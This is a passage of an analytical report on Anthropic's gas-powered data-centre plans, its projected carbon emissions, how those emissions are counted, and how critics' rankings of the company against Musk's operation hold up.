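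Anthropic will also pay for the fuel at these sites, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026), which cites the amended prospectus of 2 November. Because a rise in the gas price would cost Anthropic money, it has some reason to want efficient plants or other sources of power. Maintenance is a further risk for the whole industry. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that some developers are wrecking their turbines because they don't know how to maintain them.

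Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in the risk section of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the mention of gas prices is weak evidence of how much gas Anthropic will burn. The disclosure that some sites will have dedicated gas plants is stronger evidence because it describes a plan.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started by the end of June, but had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. If any of those power agreements are for gas plants that open in 2028, Anthropic could be paying for them until 2048. By contrast, it can leave both SpaceX agreements by the end of May 2027.

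Worland (2026) reported in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that Anthropic is also moving from space in other companies' data centres to sites dedicated to its own use. At Colossus, Anthropic could say that the turbines were there before it arrived, but that will be harder to say about a site that a developer plans around its needs.

### The $3.4 billion generator purchase

On 8 November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators. Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* that OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in Texas, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but in late September it took over the orders and the installation work instead.

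The newspaper relied on one person with knowledge of the deal, and both companies declined to comment. But EconoTimes found that OnePWR's financial adviser, Piper Sandler, lists a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed AI lab, so the report is very probably right. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls the deal the largest purchase of power-generation equipment by an AI company.

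The generators have about 40 per cent more capacity than the 41 permanent turbines in Southaven. Joshi estimates that they would emit about 6 million tonnes of CO2e a year. At 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would have to run at about 80 per cent of capacity all year to emit that much, which is plausible if they are a data centre's main source of power. The estimate would be far too high if Anthropic used them as backup. Nobody has reported where they will go. Joshi also mistakenly calls OnePWR a turbine manufacturer and dates the deal to November, but neither error affects his estimate.

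This purchase is better evidence for Joshi's view of Anthropic than anything he had in May. In Memphis, the company was short of chips and took a site that was already running. This time it was buying the power equipment itself, after months of criticism over Colossus, and it chose gas. Speed was probably part of the reason again, since taking over a two-year-old order lets a buyer skip much of the queue.

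Anthropic has other gas arrangements. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI data centres, it has signed a deal for 300 to 500 MW with Enchanted Rock, whose generators use small V12 gas engines. Its main campus in Texas will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. The Caterpillar machines may be meant for that campus, so adding these figures could count some capacity twice.

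Anthropic's rivals are getting power in similar ways. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta has a similar deal with Enchanted Rock, and that OpenAI is about to open a 1.4 GW off-grid campus in Texas powered by more than 500 gas engines.

### Plans for other energy sources

In February Anthropic promised to bring new power generation online to match its data centres' demand. In October it published commitments to communities near its data centres, in which it said much of the new generation would run on natural gas. In a passage that Joshi quotes, Anthropic said gas "can be brought online quickly", can follow changes in demand and is abundant in the places it is considering. It promised to invest in carbon removal to "help address emissions".

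Anthropic also said it was "working to broaden our energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies". But Better Data Center Project could find no public commitment by Anthropic to renewable power in the United States, and only two elsewhere, in Norway and Canada. The Norwegian commitment is a $4.7 billion lease from the data centre company Bitdeer. The Canadian site belongs to EverWind, which in October announced a $10 billion plan for a campus at Point Tupper, Nova Scotia, and new renewable energy projects around the province.

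The Canadian project looks more useful for the climate, because it includes new power generation. Norway already gets nearly all its electricity from dams and wind farms, so a data centre there has a very low average emissions rate. But if it uses hydropower that Norway would otherwise have exported, power stations in neighbouring countries may burn more gas to replace it.

Joshi says that in the prospectus Anthropic dismisses renewables as too expensive. That would be a change from July 2025, when the company expected solar, batteries and geothermal to be among the most economical choices. Both views could be reasonable, because a solar farm that produces cheap electricity can still be an expensive way to run chips all night.

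### An estimate of 32 million tonnes in 2028

Better Data Center Project has made the most detailed estimate of Anthropic's total emissions. Its researchers counted 15 GW of computing capacity that Anthropic had contracted by October 2026 and linked between 5.9 and 9.6 GW of it to particular sites. For each site, they worked out which power plants would supply the electricity in 2028. About a quarter of the total, 2.5 GW, would come from gas plants on site, and 80 per cent of that capacity is simple-cycle turbines and engines.

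The rest would come from the grid, where they counted only the plants that would run more to meet Anthropic's demand. On that basis, 87 per cent of its power in 2028 would come from gas and 11 per cent from coal. Its emissions would be between 17 and 38 million tonnes of CO2e, with a central estimate of 32 million. The range reflects uncertainty about how heavily the chips will be used and how much electricity the cooling will need.

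The central estimate may be somewhat high. It implies an average draw of about 7.6 GW, or four-fifths of the highest figure for capacity at known sites. If those sites ran at 66 per cent of capacity, as Guidi and colleagues assumed for large data centres, the total would be nearer 27 million tonnes, and construction delays would reduce it further. But the estimate also leaves out at least 5 GW of contracted capacity that the researchers couldn't link to a site.

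They compared Anthropic with three much larger companies and with the power plants of California.

| | Million tonnes of CO2e a year | Year | How the grid's emissions are counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 to 38 | 2028, forecast | Marginal plants |
| Google | 15 | 2025, reported | Average mix |
| Microsoft | 12 | 2025, reported | Average mix |
| Meta | 5.9 | 2025, reported | Average mix |
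| California's power plants | 31.1 | 2024 | Actual emissions |

Better Data Center Project says Anthropic's emissions in 2028 could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined in 2025. The three companies' emissions add up to 32.9 million tonnes, which is just above the central estimate for Anthropic and is exceeded only near the top of the range.

The comparison also mixes methods and years. Google, Microsoft and Meta calculate their grid emissions using the grid's average rate. Applying the US average to the three-quarters of Anthropic's electricity that comes from the grid, and 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour to the rest, would cut the central estimate from 32 to about 26 million tonnes. The three larger companies are also building quickly, so their totals for 2028 will probably be well above those for 2025. Some electricity may also be counted in both Google's and Anthropic's totals,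 because Google supplies Anthropic with computing.

The researchers also calculate that Anthropic's electricity will be at least 35 per cent more carbon-intensive than the US grid average. They take this as a sign that the company builds where grids rely on coal and gas, but the figure doesn't show that. In most of the United States, gas and coal plants meet extra demand, so by the researchers' method a new data centre almost anywhere would look dirtier than the average.

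Even 26 million tonnes would be a lot for one company. It is about nine times what Anthropic's share of the two Colossus sites appeared to emit under the May terms, assuming 1.6 million tonnes from Colossus 1 and 1.2 million from a quarter of Colossus 2. Most of Anthropic's future emissions will probably come from outside Memphis, even though the public argument is mostly about Memphis.

### Whose emissions are they?

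Most companies report greenhouse gases in three groups, or "scopes". Scope 1 covers fuel a company burns, such as gas in its own generators. Scope 2 covers the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its supply chain, which normally includes computing it rents from a cloud company.

Emissions from the gas that SpaceX burns in Southaven count in SpaceX's Scope 1. Anthropic's share would most likely count in its Scope 3, which California's new law doesn't require it to report until 2027. When Anthropic runs Claude in a Google data centre, the emissions from the electricity count in Google's Scope 2 and Anthropic's Scope 3. Emissions from generators that Anthropic owned and operated would count in its Scope 1. Its move to dedicated sites could therefore sharply increase the emissions it reports as its own, even if its total electricity use hardly changed.

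Companies can also calculate Scope 2 in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method lets a company subtract renewable electricity it has paid for under contract, even if the power enters the grid somewhere else. Hugging Face's *Power, Heat, and Intelligence* notes that data centre operators often report the market-based figure, which is usually much lower. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish location-based totals as well, so outsiders can make comparisons like the one above.

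Anthropic has published neither kind of figure. Joshi says it has never disclosed "any energy, emissions or environmental data of any kind". This is slightly exaggerated, since he wrote in May that its announcement of the Colossus deal had revealed something meaningful about its energy use. His complaint is fair for emissions, which outsiders have had to estimate from contracts, permits and satellite pictures.

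However, a company can disclose its emissions well and still turn to fossil fuels. Amazon publishes its emissions and was once known for buying renewable energy, but Joshi found that fossil fuels account for 64 per cent of the power Amazon is seeking for new data centres.

### Does Anthropic pollute more than Musk's company?

Climate Power announced on 9 November that Anthropic "now has a bigger air pollution footprint" than Musk's company. But on 24 July the campaign group's tracker had given Anthropic 59 points out of 100, close to Google and Meta on 61 and far above xAI on 6, according to Trellis.

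The July scores weighted on-site gas generation and the grid's carbon intensity equally, but neither factor directly measures NOx or PM2.5. Catalysts remove most of a turbine's NOx, so a company's gas capacity is a poor guide to the pollution its neighbours breathe.

Climate Power didn't explain in its announcement whether planned power plants count, or whether Colossus counts towards its owner's score or its tenant's. The July scores suggest it counts towards the owner's. Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1 by then, yet it scored almost ten times as many points as xAI. In the November announcement, Climate Power also treated the Memphis complex as Musk's and described Anthropic only as "connected" to it.

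If the tracker still works that way, Anthropic overtook Musk's company without any of the Memphis turbines being counted in its total. Most of Anthropic's other on-site gas plants are still only planned, so the ranking very likely includes plants that aren't running yet. Climate Power's president, Lori Lodes, would then be wrong to say that Anthropic "is outpolluting" Musk's operation today. If the group now counts Colossus under its tenant instead, Anthropic moved up partly because Musk's turbines were added to its total. Either way, the ranking doesn't show that people near Anthropic's other sites have worse air than people in Southaven.

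Lodes's claim about the direction of change is better supported. She says Anthropic was one of the cleaner companies when Climate Power began its tracker, and the July scores support this. Most of the evidence that Anthropic relies heavily on gas became public after that.

### Joshi's view in November

Joshi published his new briefing on 11 November, during the UN climate conference. He now estimates that Anthropic's upcoming data centres could emit nearly 20 million tonnes of CO2e a year, which is towards the low end of Better Data Center Project's range. He says the company has "one of the worst recent records on fossil fuels" and accuses it of "a total disregard for climate priorities".

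According to his figures, developers of a selection of major US data centre projects are getting 70 per cent of their power from fossil fuels, 15 per cent from grids that partly burn them and 15 per cent from renewables. Better Data Center Project similarly expects less than 20 per cent of the electricity from data centres' dedicated power plants to be renewable by 2032. Anthropic is therefore doing what most of the industry does, as Joshi argued in May when he called Colossus "the norm".

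He also repeats an analyst's estimate that Colossus handles half of all requests to Claude. The analyst based this on Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, but the estimate is uncertain because some chips cost more to rent than others and Anthropic uses some of its computing for training. If the estimate is roughly right, Colossus is central to Anthropic's service now, even if its share shrinks by 2028.

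The deal is more typical in its use of gas than in the way xAI installed the turbines. Anthropic plans to run several more data centres on gas, and much of the equipment will be the less efficient kind. But there seems to be no public evidence that Anthropic or its other landlords have put dozens of turbines beside houses without permits. If the plants at its future sites have catalysts and stand further from homes, they could burn as much gas per megawatt-hour as Southaven and still do far less harm to people living nearby.

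Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Joshi, Climate Power or Better Data Center Project. Its closest thing to an answer is an October promise to invest in carbon removal, with no amount or date in the passages Joshi quotes. Removing 32 million tonnes would cost $3.2 billion a year at $100 a tonne, a price most removal companies have yet to reach. That is close to one month's rent to SpaceX at full capacity, which is about $3.1 billion under the terms in Anthropic's October prospectus, up from $1.25 billion under those SpaceX disclosed in May.
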